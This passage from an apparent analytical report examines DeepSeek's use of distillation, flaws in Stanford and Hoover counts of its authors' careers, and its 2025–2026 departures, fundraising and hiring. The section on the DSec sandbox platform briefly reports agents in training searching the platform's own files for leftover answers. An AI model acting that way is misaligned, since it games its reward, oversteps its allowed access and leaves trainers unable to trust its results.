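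McGuire argues that distillation nevertheless saved DeepSeek hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in research. He doesn't show how he reached this estimate, which is hard to reconcile with 150,000 exchanges unless DeepSeek used other companies' models far more than that. Distillation probably did save some money, though, because good answers from a stronger model give a team a target and can spare it many experiments on how to write its own training examples.

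Distillation might also explain part of the difference between V4's public and private test scores. A model that learns from another model's answers to familiar kinds of questions may do well on those and badly on unusual ones. But tuning for popular tests would produce the same pattern, and readers can't distinguish the two explanations using the scores alone.

The crackdown may provide a better test. If American companies cut off access and DeepSeek's lag grows while its chip supply stays the same, then distillation did much to keep its models close to the frontier. The nine-month figure in Ahmed could be an early sign of this, but export controls were also tightening the chip supply over the same period.

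### How much credit DeepSeek's team deserves

About four months after OpenAI first showed a reasoning model, o1, DeepSeek's R1 matched it in mathematics and programming, though not in factual knowledge. The team knew from o1 that training with rewards could produce such a model, and V3's training data probably included some text from the web written by OpenAI's models. There is no public evidence that R1 depended on copied reasoning, and there are good technical reasons to doubt that it did.

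The claim has to be weaker for V4, which was about eight months behind the frontier on CAISI's broad set of tests and perhaps half that on the tests DeepSeek chose. Anthropic's account also gives more reason to think that American models helped with V4's later training. American hardware may have helped too. US officials say that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which it could not legally buy, and McGuire points out that DeepSeek named the chips it used in its V3 report but not in its V4 report.

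Most of this help wouldn't have been available without frontier labs, but none of it depended on anyone leaving one. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how far behind its models would be if they hadn't learned from American models' answers. DeepSeek could find out by repeating V4's post-training without those answers and comparing the result with V4 on private tests.

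## Who wrote DeepSeek's papers: the counts of 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek's own staff designed and trained V3, R1 and V4, however much the company learned from American models. The author lists on its papers are the fullest public record of who those staff were. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University used the lists to reconstruct the team's careers in two studies. The first study is the source of the claim that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers never left China.

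Both studies are about American competitiveness. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) published a short version of the first for policymakers, *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), which urges the United States to work harder to attract and keep researchers. Zegart and Johnston did not set out to find people who had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so using their figures to judge alumni-based tracking takes some care.

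### How the counts work

They used OpenAlex, a free catalogue of papers. For each paper, its software assigns every author to a personal profile and links the address under the author's name to an institution. A profile is therefore a rough career history. If somebody published from Nanjing University in 2018 and New York University in 2021, the profile shows a move from China to the United States.

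For their April 2025 report, Zegart and Johnston took everyone credited on the papers for DeepSeek LLM, V2, V3, R1 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a June 2024 model for writing programs. They collected the profiles in February 2025 and wrote software to put each person's affiliations in order. The report wrongly describes these five papers as all of the company's open research up to then. It leaves out DeepSeekMath and the paper on the Fire-Flyer 2 cluster, both from 2024, so the count misses anyone credited only on the cluster paper.

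The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, published the update in June 2026. Johnston and Zegart added the papers on V3.2 and V4 and applied a stricter rule for including authors.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with a known affiliation | 201 | 271 |
| Recorded only at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24.4%) | 80 (29.5%) |
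| Five or more years in the United States | 9 | 13 |
| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |

In the first study, 31 authors had spent just one year in the United States and nine had spent two to four years. In the second, 70.3 per cent of those who had moved between countries ended up in China, and people who had stayed longer in the United States were no more likely to remain there.

These percentages leave out authors with no recorded affiliation, a group that grew from 22 people in 2025, a tenth of the pool, to 85 in 2026, nearly a quarter. For 2025, the share who had only ever been in China would be 50 per cent if all 22 had worked abroad and 60 per cent if none had. The same calculation for 2026 gives a range of 41 to 65 per cent, so the small fall between the two studies is very weak evidence of a real change.

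The evidence for a rise in American affiliations is no stronger. When authors without records are included, the share with American affiliations rose only from 22.0 to 22.5 per cent.

The authors without records are probably younger than the rest. Ten of those missing in 2025 did have profiles, averaging about four publications and fewer than nine citations, and Zegart and Johnston think they were mostly junior. Junior researchers have had less time to work abroad, so the true share who had only been in China is more likely near the top of each range than the bottom.

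### "Not so green after all"

To show that DeepSeek's talent was "not so green after all", Zegart and Johnston compared its authors with the 265 people credited on OpenAI's o1 system card, a report that accompanied the model. They singled out the 31 people credited on all five DeepSeek papers, whom they called the Key Team.

| Group | Average citations | Median citations | Median h-index |
|---|---|---|---|
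| All DeepSeek authors | 1,059 | 249 | 7 |
| Key Team | 1,554 | 501 | 10 |
| OpenAI's o1 authors | 4,403 | 338 | 6 |

A researcher with an h-index of 10 has written ten papers with at least ten citations each. A few very famous people raise OpenAI's average far above its median. Zegart and Johnston conclude that many of DeepSeek's central contributors had better publication records than their counterparts at OpenAI.

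But they compare DeepSeek's most regular authors with everyone on OpenAI's list. When everyone on both lists is included, OpenAI's median citation count is higher, at 338 to 249, though DeepSeek's authors have a slightly higher h-index. A fair match for the Key Team would be the staff credited on several consecutive OpenAI reports.

Citations also depend on what an employer publishes. OpenAI revealed little about how it trained GPT-4 or o1, so an engineer could have spent three years training them and earned hardly any citations for the methods. DeepSeek publishes much more and credits almost everybody. *DeepSeek-R1* names contributors whom the V3 report had listed under data annotation or business and compliance, and every citation of R1 counts as much for them as for those who ran the training.

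By the 2026 count, the pool had gained 133 names in about a year, many of them presumably new to the field, yet the median citation count had nearly tripled. Johnston and Zegart attribute part of the rise to how quickly other researchers took up DeepSeek's 2025 work. The authors had become better known, but citation counts don't measure how much more they had learned.

Citation counts also don't measure experience in training large models. A doctoral student can earn hundreds of citations for a paper whose experiments ran on eight chips. The engineers who kept High-Flyer's cluster running had years of experience with large-scale work, but little reason to publish any of it before 2024.

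### Authors, researchers and employees

The author pool is not a staff list, and not everyone in it is a researcher. Zegart and Johnston place 148 of the 197 people credited on V3 in research and engineering, 30 in data annotation, 17 in business and compliance, and two in more than one category. By DeepSeek's own description, then, nearly a quarter of the authors did no research or engineering. *DeepSeek-V4* lists 48 people under business and compliance.

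DeepSeek has also changed whom it lists as an author. The DeepSeek LLM paper had 86 authors and listed another 53 contributors separately, most of them data annotators. Forty of the 53 became authors on later papers. Stanford HAI reasonably concludes that the core team relied on a wider group inside the company who did not always get credit. Because of those 40, the author pool would have grown after the first paper even if DeepSeek had hired nobody.

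A cumulative pool keeps everyone who was ever on a paper. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) uses an asterisk to mark authors who had left the team, as do DeepSeek's other recent papers. The 356 authors in the 2026 pool therefore include former employees and former interns as well as current staff.

Some of the 356 may not be separate people. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* credits a "Y.K. Li", while the V3.2 paper lists a "Yukun Li" but no "Y.K. Li". "Y.X. Wei" also seems to have become "Yixuan Wei", and "Z.Z. Ren" became "Zhizhou Ren" in the V4 paper. Exact name matching counts each of these researchers twice unless someone corrects the list by hand.

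### People who share a name

Finding the right person in OpenAlex is even harder. Chinese names usually appear in research papers in pinyin, the standard spelling in Latin letters, without tone marks. Many names that differ in Chinese then look identical, so software has to guess from subjects, co-authors and addresses which papers are by the same person.

Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, measured how accurately OpenAlex matches papers to scholars. They sampled 900 Chinese scholars who had published in leading journals between 2019 and 2023, used a language model with web search to establish which papers each had written, and compared these lists with the OpenAlex profiles. Of the 900, 87 had more than one profile and 72 had none. Among 900 American scholars, 54 had more than one and 108 had none.

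Zhao and Chen also looked at precision, the share of papers in a profile that belong to that person. They describe it as "not high" in any of the regions they studied, and attribute this to the difficulty of separating people with the same name. For instance, one profile for "Zhiguo Zhang" had three unrelated sets of institutions, which probably belonged to three different people. Their reference lists may contain mistakes, since a language model helped to compile them. The study also covered only journal papers, while AI researchers publish mostly at conferences and as preprints, so the error rate for DeepSeek's authors could be higher or lower.

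The 2025 study shows clear signs of having combined the records of different people with the same name. Zegart and Johnston put Liang among researchers who moved several times between China and the United States, but according to the Bloomberg profile, he had never studied or worked outside mainland China. They also list Zhenda Xie as having spent eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Optica, a society for optics researchers. The Zhenda Xie at DeepSeek took a doctorate at Tsinghua and interned at Microsoft in Beijing, so the American years most likely belong to an optics researcher of the same name.

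Peiyi Wang, who helped create R1-Zero, is another example. Zegart and Johnston's data give Wang an affiliation with Boston College and a career that moved from China to the United States and stayed there. But the V4 paper lists Wang without an asterisk, as a current member of DeepSeek's team. The study also counts "Y.Q. Wang", for whom DeepSeek gives only initials, as one of four authors who had never studied or worked in China, because of an affiliation with the university in Mainz, Germany. Nobody could be confident of finding the right person from two initials and one of the most common surnames in the world.

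The American affiliations look odd for a company that builds language models. At least ten of the 65 institutions are hospitals, health-care groups or drug companies, including Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and Amgen. One or two of these may be genuine, because some AI researchers work on medical images, but ten are hard to believe. The data also go back to 1989, before most of DeepSeek's researchers were born.

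### Addresses linked to the wrong place

OpenAlex can also identify the right person but get the institution wrong. Papers give addresses as ordinary text, in many forms and with many misspellings. The University of British Columbia appears in almost 200,000 versions. Software links each version to an entry in a registry of research organisations. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem*, a July 2026 note to people who screen researchers for security risks, explains how these links go wrong.

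For most academic institutions, more than 98 per cent of the links are correct. They are less reliable for companies and small institutes, which may have short names, few publications or no entry in the registry. For example, papers from a centre called Optical Sciences at the University of Arizona were linked to a company of the same name. The organisation checked about 2.5 million addresses that its software had linked to 192 organisations on government watch lists and removed 6,191 wrong links. It advises analysts never to treat a match as definitive and to read the original address, since a mistake can delay a researcher's grant or lead to an investigation.

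A mistake of this sort probably explains Daya Guo's entry. Zegart and Johnston describe Guo as moving between China, Britain and the United States, partly because of an affiliation with "Microsoft Research (United Kingdom)". But Guo's long internship was with Microsoft's research lab in China. If the software picked the wrong branch, it recorded the most useful fact in Guo's record, a long connection with a large corporate AI lab, as a stay in Britain.

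Even a 2 per cent error rate matters for the claim that somebody has only ever been in China, because a single wrong foreign link is enough to overturn it. The median author in the 2025 study had 24 publications. If each had a 98 per cent chance of a correct link, and the errors were independent, the chance that all 24 were right would be

0.98²⁴ ≈ 0.62

so 38 per cent of such authors would have at least one wrong affiliation. The true figure is probably lower, since the software treats a repeated address in the same way each time, and a wrong link may still lead to another Chinese institution. But many of the short American stays could have come about like this. A single paper with a wrong link is enough to create a one-year stay, by far the most common length in the 2025 data.

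### Which way the errors push

The errors do not all push the results in the same direction:

| Error | Share recorded only in China | Experience at AI companies | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several people merged into one profile | Too low | Sometimes invented | Too high |
| One person split across several profiles | Too high | Sometimes hidden | Too low |
| Address linked to the wrong institution | Probably too low | Invented or hidden | Unaffected |
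| Author missing from the catalogue | Probably too low | Hidden | Median probably too high |
| Job or internship that led to no publication | Too high | Hidden | Unaffected |

Most of the errors about countries that can be checked against other sources add foreign experience. Liang and Guo are both wrongly recorded as having worked abroad, and the same is probably true of Xie and Wang. The share of DeepSeek's authors who had never worked outside China was therefore probably higher than 55 per cent, which strengthens Zegart and Johnston's main point about Chinese universities but weakens what they say about the American contribution.

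A profile that merges two people also tends to have more citations and more countries than a correct one. American ties and high citation counts would therefore go together to some extent even if nobody had learned anything in the United States. The 49 authors with American ties made up less than a quarter of the pool but had almost half of its citations, and Zegart and Johnston describe them as among the most accomplished people in it. In the update, the 80 authors with such ties averaged 4,108 citations. Time at a good American university may well have helped some of them, but these figures can't show how much.

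A government that decided to watch the 49 would be watching some of the wrong people.

By contrast, the data undercount employers. Of the 499 institutions worldwide in the 2025 data, only 17 were private companies. The list of American institutions includes neither Nvidia nor Microsoft, although some of DeepSeek's staff had worked or interned at one of them. Such gaps matter most for alumni-based tracking, because people often acquire the know-how it is meant to follow in jobs that produce no papers.

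### How the Key Team stayed at 31

The Hoover Institution's summary of the update describes the Key Team as having "held steady in size" at 31, even though some of its members had left DeepSeek by then. The count now covers people credited on all seven papers.

DeepSeek credits people even after they leave. The V4 paper marks three Key Team members as departed (Bingxuan Wang, Chong Ruan and Daya Guo) but still lists them, so Johnston and Zegart could count them.

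That doesn't quite explain the number. Anyone credited on all seven papers was also credited on the first five, so the team can lose members but can't gain any, and it could stay at 31 only by keeping all the same people. Thirty of the original 31 names appear on both new papers. Fuli Luo, whom the V3 report had already marked as departed, is on neither.

The original list also seems to have had one name too many. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists 39 authors on its front page, but not Yanhong Xu, whom Zegart and Johnston include in the Key Team. So only 29 of the 31 original names appear on all seven papers.

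The most likely explanation for the unchanged total is that the papers spell some names differently. The coding paper credits "Yukun Li" and "Y. Wu", while the V3 report lists "Y.K. Li" and "Yu Wu". An exact comparison of names would have wrongly excluded both people from the first Key Team. If Johnston and Zegart matched names more carefully the second time, they could have added a person or two they had missed and reached 31 again by coincidence. Or they may have carried the old figure over by mistake.

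The team's apparent travel history changed more than its size. In 2025, 28 members had known affiliations, and 14 of those had only ever been in China. By 2026, only ten members fit that description. If only one or two names had changed, at least two of those 14 must have acquired a foreign affiliation, or lost their records, within about 14 months. They may have taken posts overseas, but a change in the catalogue seems much more likely.

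*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) no longer credits Bingxuan Wang, Ruan or Guo, so the next count of the Key Team should shrink by at least three if members must also appear on that paper.

The name "Key Team" also makes the group sound more important than it is. The list is a good record of who stayed a long time and worked on many models, but a poor guide to who did the most difficult work. It can't be longer than the shortest author list, the 39 names on the coding paper, and it leaves out anyone who didn't work on that model. Only eight of R1's 18 core contributors are on it. It omits Yu Wu, who led post-training, and Zhibin Gou, who proposed one of the settings that made R1's training work.

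### Two medians for the same year

The Key Team's median citation count for 2025 also differs between the studies. It is 501 in the original report, but the update describes a rise "from roughly 700 to 1,200". The summary does not explain the difference.

The median for all authors is 249 in both studies. It should have changed too if Zegart and Johnston had recalculated the old figure from a newer version of OpenAlex, in which some profiles had gained papers or citations.

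Another possibility is that they recalculated the median for the new Key Team, whose 31 members are slightly different. The median of 31 numbers is the 16th in order, and replacing one person moves it by one place at most. For that to raise the median from 501 to 700, the next author up would need about 700 citations, which could happen in a group whose citation counts vary so widely. The remaining explanations are that they used data from a later month, when R1 had been cited more often, or that somebody made a mistake.

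The increase to 1,200 is 140 per cent when measured from 501 and about 71 per cent when measured from 700. Neither percentage is evidence of whether the team had worked at a frontier lab.

### A count that would measure frontier-lab experience

Neither study directly measures experience at frontier labs, because their main results sort people by country instead of employer. The closest evidence in either study is one author with a Google affiliation, which Zegart and Johnston mark as current. In OpenAlex, "current" means the latest affiliation listed on a publication. The person may have worked at Google before DeepSeek, moved there afterwards, or only share a name with a Google employee.

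OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the 65 American institutions. This is weak evidence that none of the authors had worked at either company, since many of the companies' staff publish little. The American list can't show whether any had worked at Google DeepMind, which is based in London and would probably count as British.

A better count would start with a smaller group of people and spend much more time on each:

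1. Select people by what they did. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the work of its core contributors, and for the other models the research and engineering lists are a reasonable start. Annotators, lawyers and sales staff should be left for a separate count.
2. Sort out the names by hand. This means combining different spellings and finding the Chinese characters, which distinguish many people whose names look the same in pinyin.
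3. Build a dated job history for each person from CVs, personal websites, professional networking profiles and doctoral theses.
4. Compare the names with the frontier labs' own contributor lists, which can include engineers who never wrote an academic paper. Any match would need checking, since it could be another namesake.
5. Record the employer, the department, the dates and whether the person was an employee or an intern. "No frontier-lab job" and "history incomplete" must be separate answers, because a blank year in a CV could be either.

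The results should separate employees from interns, and frontier labs from large corporate AI labs such as Microsoft Research Asia. They should also separate people by role, because one former OpenAI employee who led R1's training would matter far more than five who joined to work on the chatbot's website.

Such a count would also need a test of how many people it missed. Someone who does not know the answers could apply the same method to a company known to have hired from the big labs, such as 01.AI. If the search found 80 per cent of the known cases there, it would have a one-in-five chance of missing a single frontier-lab alumnus at DeepSeek. If there were three, the chance of missing them all would be only 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, assuming the chances were independent. A search that found nobody would therefore be good evidence against a group of experienced recruits but much weaker evidence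 against a single one.

R1's 18 core contributors are the obvious place to begin, because the group is small and their contributions are unusually well documented. The public record has gaps even for them, so some of their job histories might have to come from former colleagues.

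## Departures, new money and experienced hires, late 2025 to December 2026

When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, fifteen months after R1, 16 of R1's 18 core contributors still worked there. They had stayed even though rivals had good reason to hire them. According to DigitalToday, the two who had left were Daya Guo, who joined ByteDance, and Haowei Zhang, whose next employer is not public. At the time, DeepSeek was negotiating with outside investors, and it soon began to advertise for experienced people, whom it had mostly avoided hiring in its first two years.

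### Who left, and where they went

Chinese reports describe a run of departures starting in the second half of 2025. In *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures*, KrASIA counts at least five key researchers who went to Tencent, Xiaomi, ByteDance and the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai. Wan (2026) wrote in *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* that rivals had hired people away from all four of DeepSeek's core technical lines: base models, reasoning, reading text from images, and models that handle several kinds of data.

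PEdaily, LabIndex and DigitalToday between them name six people:

| Researcher | Known at DeepSeek for | Next employer | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuli Luo | V2 and V3 | Xiaomi, head of its MiMo model team | Joined November 2025 |
| Bingxuan Wang | The first language model | Tencent, Hunyuan model team | Joined late 2025 |
| Chong Ruan | Models for images and text | DeepRoute.ai, chief scientist | Joined January 2026 |
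| Haoran Wei | Reading text from images | Not public | Left around February 2026 |
| Daya Guo | R1 | ByteDance, a head of agent work in its Seed lab | Joined April 2026 |
| Haowei Zhang | R1 | Not public | Left by April 2026 |

Dating the losses by when people started new jobs makes them look more sudden than they were. At least two of the best-known departures came before the supposed wave. DeepSeek's V3 report had already marked Luo as a former team member, and according to LabIndex, Ruan left in early 2025, about a year before joining DeepRoute.ai.

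Reports of Guo's pay also differ. Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale* puts it at close to 100 million yuan ($14 million) a year, while Wan describes a rumoured total package of about that size. The total is easier to believe, because ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) gives 20 million yuan as the top annual pay for elite specialists, and 100 million would be five years' pay at that rate.

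PEdaily reports that hardly anyone has left DeepSeek to start a company, and that most leavers have moved to another employer or returned to a university. It is unusual in China at the moment for so few leavers to start companies. Junyang Lin, for example, left Alibaba, where he had led the Qwen models, in March 2026 and within months had raised money at a $2 billion valuation, without a product or an announced company name. PEdaily suggests that DeepSeek produces few founders partly because its flat structure has few managers, so few employees have the sort of title that attracts investors.

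These moves carry know-how to other Chinese companies. Guo would remember failed experiments that the R1 paper leaves out, and ByteDance can now ask about them. The same is happening on a larger scale between other firms. ChinaTechNews reports that nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's Seed team in a year, about 30 of them for Tencent. A recruiter quoted there thinks that only about a dozen companies in China can still afford heavy spending on pre-training. If so, experienced people who want to keep doing that work in China can only move among those companies.

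A single recruit's contribution is harder to judge. Xiaomi can also hire from many other companies and read DeepSeek's papers, so its progress under Luo does not clearly show whether people who leave DeepSeek take its skill with them.

### How low is the attrition?

Tech Buzz China reported in June 2026 that 25 of the 391 authors on DeepSeek's 27 technical papers had left:

25 / 391 ≈ 6.4 per cent

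It does not explain how it counted. The figure most likely comes from the asterisks that mark leavers' names in the papers. If so, 25 is a minimum, because someone who left and never appeared on a later paper would have no asterisk. It is also unclear whether the count treats former interns as departures, current staff or neither.

The percentage also covers the two and a half years since the first paper, not a single year. The 25 departures average ten a year, which would be roughly 5 per cent of a staff of about 200. The 391 include everybody credited since January 2024, among them people who had joined a few months earlier and barely had time to leave.

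The more central the group, the higher the share who have left:

- Ten of the nearly 300 contributors to V4 had gone by the time the report came out, or between 3 and 4 per cent.
- Two of R1's 18 core contributors had gone, or 11 per cent.
- Two of the 15 people who appear most often on the papers for DeepSeek LLM, V2 and V3 had gone, or 13 per cent.
- Four of the original 31 members of the Key Team had gone (Luo, Wang, Ruan and Guo), also 13 per cent.

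The groups overlap, and they are so small that one more resignation would raise the R1 figure from 11 to 17 per cent. But the pattern is unsurprising, because the central people had been there longest and competitors knew their names from the papers.

DeepSeek hired several times as many people as it lost. DigitalToday counts 212 research and engineering staff in December 2025 and 270 on the V4 report, an increase of 27 per cent in less than five months. LabIndex adds that no group had left together, which would have done more damage than the same number of separate departures because a group can take a whole working method with it.

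### Outside money as a way to keep staff

Liang has said that losing people worries him more than anything else. At the investor meeting in May 2026, he called team stability the one core interest DeepSeek could not compromise on, and said that money and other resources were easy to get by comparison. Wan quotes him as saying that DeepSeek would certainly achieve AGI if the team stayed together.

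Pay was one weak point. DeepSeek had promised staff equity or options, but nobody knew what these were worth because no outsider had ever bought a share. LabIndex reported in March that employees had begun to question the value of their equity and options as the competitors MiniMax and Zhipu went public and their shares rose. Liang had recently started work on a valuation.

The first funding round opened the next month. Phoenix Technology's *DeepSeek成立以来规模最大扩招，意味着什么？* (2026) reports that the valuation rose from about $10 billion in April to nearly $59 billion when the round closed in mid-June. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion, the group around the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and a state fund for the AI industry just under 1 billion.

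The terms were very favourable to Liang. In 2023 he had briefly met investors and proposed a cap on their returns, and none of them invested. Three years later they agreed to a five-year ban on selling and, according to Tech Buzz China, left him all the votes. He had once ruled out fundraising, a stock-market listing and commercialisation altogether, according to the introduction to the May transcript in Sinocism's English translation.

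Tech Buzz China argues that the round was mainly a way to protect the team. DeepSeek's budget supports this. A person close to the company put its spending at $300 million to $500 million a year, so $7.4 billion would last 15 to 25 years. LabIndex had also described Liang's efforts to reassure staff about their options before the round began, so he did not invent that motive afterwards to impress investors.

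Retention can't explain all of the fundraising, however. DeepSeek already had a valuation in June, which was enough to make options worth something. By the autumn it was raising a second round, which PEdaily puts at more than 100 billion yuan and describes as still not fully closed in mid-November. The company also planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest AI chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, so the later money looks more like a way to pay for computing power.

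Liang also asked investors not to poach his employees or fund companies they might start. This request may have done as much as the options to keep staff. Tencent had hired Bingxuan Wang only months before it became the largest outside investor, and it now has a financial reason to leave the rest of the team alone. ByteDance, which is not among the reported investors, has no such reason.

PEdaily says that news of departures has been rare since the first round, and attributes this to the large option holdings of senior and important employees. The explanation is plausible, but five months is a short period, and the press tends to report only the departures of well-known people. DeepSeek also plans to list its shares in Shanghai, possibly in 2027. Staff who expect to be able to sell their shares after the listing have a good reason to stay until then, so turnover in the year or two after it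 would be a better measure of their loyalty.

### From a few posts to every department

DeepSeek began to widen its hiring before it had the new money. In March 2026 it advertised for people to work on agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. Tianyi Cui joined that month to lead the new Harness team. A harness is the software around a model that lets it act as an agent, and the team first aimed to build a rival to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In April the company advertised publicly for data-centre staff for the first time, according to *DeepSeek开启大规模招聘，团队负责人否认“不招外国人”* (2026), an article carried by the news site 华侨网.

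On 25 June, nine days after announcing the funding, DeepSeek said it was trying to at least double the size of every department. It listed 33 roles in seven categories, all open to interns. The notice repeated much of what Liang had said about hiring in earlier years. *DeepSeek on hiring spree* (Xu, 2026) reported that the company would give newcomers the most important tasks directly and had "never sought geniuses".

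There is some reason to doubt that line. One of the 33 roles was open to people of any background who had exceptional abilities and wanted to help build AGI, and the notice counted reaching the extreme in some field as an advantage. DeepSeek evidently still wanted exceptional people but did not want to insist on a particular CV. Cui also denied a rumour that the company considered only graduates of Tsinghua, Peking and Zhejiang universities. TMTPost's *面试完DeepSeek后，我有种幻灭感* (2026) reports that more than ten thousand CVs soon arrived.

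The list also included jobs that a research group does not need, such as product operations and managing specialist data in law, medicine and less common languages. In August, TechNode's *DeepSeek Expands Hiring for AI Data-Center Infrastructure* (2026) reported vacancies for people to plan, build and test data centres.

### The call for 150 engineers

The clearest break with the old policy came in September, when Cui advertised about 150 posts for engineers with two to ten years' experience. Tao (2026) noted in *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications*, an article for the state-run Global Times, that none of the posts was in research.

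The new range goes well past the old maximum of about three to five years. Its two-year minimum also excludes the new graduates who had been the company's main source of staff. Someone with three or four years of experience could have applied under either rule.

Cui's reason was that DeepSeek had ever more data, machines, training jobs, users and requests, and its existing systems might not cope. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers* lists upgrading, maintaining and rewriting those systems among the new engineers' tasks, and reports 129 million monthly users in June.

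Some of the posts were for "agent elastic computing", a term that a DeepSeek paper published two weeks later helps to explain. It describes DSec (DeepSeek Elastic Compute), a platform that supplies sandboxes. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where an agent can run commands and change files without affecting anything outside it. Agents need sandboxes during training because they learn to use a computer by trying tasks and receiving rewards for the results.

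A single training job may request up to 32,000 sandboxes. According to Yicai's *DeepSeek发新论文，作者超百人* (2026), one unit of about 160 machines supplies some 3 million a day, with up to 380,000 running at once, or about 2,400 per machine. Each machine can run so many because agents spend much of their time waiting for the model to choose the next step. About nine in ten of the lighter sandboxes use no more than 5 per cent of their reserved processing power. The platform must keep each agent's files while sharing out idle memory. It must also restrict what agents can access, since DeepSeek caught some of them searching the platform's own files for leftover answers.

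This engineering supports model training. Although the 150 included no research posts, some of the new engineers would build the equipment on which DeepSeek trains its next models, rather than work on the chatbot or the paid service.

### October to December

In October DeepSeek merged its Harness, web, app and platform teams into a product department and began urgently hiring product managers, some of them senior. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026) cited several people familiar with the matter who said the staff was growing rapidly, but gave no number.

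The newest vacancies are for teams working on agents for office tasks and for operating ordinary computer software. TechNode's *DeepSeek recruits for office and computer-use AI agent teams* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both interns and full-time staff can apply. Candidates should have extensive experience with existing agent products and understand how to train models. A student could meet the first requirement by using such products heavily, so DeepSeek is still hiring beginners alongside the experienced recruits it has added.

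### How many people work there?

Estimates of the staff vary by a factor of three, partly because they count different groups:

| Date | Figure | Whom it seems to cover | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 160 | The company's team, according to Liang | Yicai Global |
| Early 2025 | About 150 | The core team behind R1 | Tao |
| December 2025 | 212 | Research and engineering staff | DigitalToday |
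| March 2026 | Just over 100 | The research team | LabIndex |
| March 2026 | About 200 | The whole organisation | LabIndex |
| April 2026 | 270 | Research and engineering staff credited on V4 | DigitalToday |
| April 2026 | More than 300 | Total headcount | Tao, citing the news outlet Jiemian |
| June 2026 | Never above 200 | All staff, according to a person close to the company | Phoenix Technology |
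| November 2026 | Several hundred | All staff | PEdaily |

The figure for the research team is close to the June one. Phoenix Technology's source said that DeepSeek had fewer than 200 staff and that more than half of them worked on algorithms, which also gives about 100 people.

The two totals for the same spring, 200 and 300, conflict. If DeepSeek had only 200 employees, some of the 270 researchers and engineers were not employees. Some were probably interns, since DeepSeek has always used many and credits them on its papers. Others may have been on High-Flyer's payroll, and a few had already left.

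Jiemian's figure of "more than 300" could come from the V4 paper, which credits 48 people under business and compliance. Adding them to the 270 gives 318, or 308 without the ten who had left. If so, the figure counts credited contributors rather than employees. The lower figure may be out of date, since a person close to a growing company may well repeat a round number that was accurate six months earlier.

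A defensible estimate for spring 2026 is therefore 200 to 310 people. The lower figure is closer to the number of permanent employees, and the higher one includes interns and shared staff. For December, 300 to 600 is a reasonable guess. Six months of heavy recruitment must have added many people to the 200, and reaching 600 would mean that DeepSeek had already nearly doubled from 310. PEdaily's "several hundred" is consistent with any number in that range.

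### Have the beginners reached their limit?

DeepSeek's turn to experienced engineers has two plausible explanations. Bright graduates may be good enough to do the research but not to run a service for more than a hundred million people. Or the company's original way of building a team may have stopped working, for research as well as for products.

Most of the evidence from the vacancies favours the narrower explanation. All 150 posts that required experience were in engineering, while the research roles in the June notice were open to interns. Researchers can learn by trial and error, as DeepSeek's interns did with mathematical text, but an engineer who does so on a live service may cut off millions of users. Someone who has already seen large systems fail knows which mistakes to avoid. TMTPost's *大扩军之后，DeepSeek怎么走* (2026) similarly describes the expansion as a belated effort to build the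 organisation that a platform company needs.

DeepSeek had also relied on High-Flyer's experienced engineers from the start, so looking for experienced people to run larger systems mostly continues its original approach to staffing.

The argument for the broader explanation is based on DeepSeek's results. V4 was about eight months behind the frontier on the US government's tests, and by December another Chinese company had the best open-weight model. If young researchers were still enough, one might expect DeepSeek to have kept its lead in China. LabIndex also limits the old hiring policy to the years before 2025, which implies that the company had relaxed it well before the September advertisement.

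But a shortage of chips would produce the same results, and Liang blames a lack of computing power. Moonshot may simply have had more of it, or used it better. DeepSeek may also have chosen its priorities badly. LabIndex reports that DeepSeek updated its models for agents and programming less often than its Chinese competitors did while it pursued less fashionable research. None of these explanations would show that the researchers were too inexperienced.

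The DSec paper makes the distinction between research and engineering less clear. When models learned mostly from text and from problems with known answers, a small group could handle the software for training with rewards, and one intern wrote DeepSeek's first version alone. Training agents takes hundreds of thousands of sandboxes, so part of what used to be research has become large-scale engineering. Graduates may need more colleagues with experience than before, even if they are as good at research as they were in 2024.

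The careers of the people who joined the research team in 2025 and 2026 would help settle the question. If most of the people newly listed on the V3.2 and V4 papers are recent graduates, DeepSeek still trusts recent graduates with its models. If many of them have eight or ten years of experience, the old policy has ended in the research team, where it mattered most. The Hoover Institution's count does not sort the newcomers by experience.

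### Has anyone come from a frontier lab?

No report of the 2026 hiring names a recruit from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The two most prominent newcomers came from finance. Cui, hired for the main product team, had worked for Jane Street, an American trading firm, according to *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team* (Chow, 2026). Cui had also co-founded a quantitative trading company in Hong Kong, the kind of business DeepSeek itself came from. Wentao Yan, who became chief financial officer in September, had been a partner at the venture arm of the investment firm Hillhouse.

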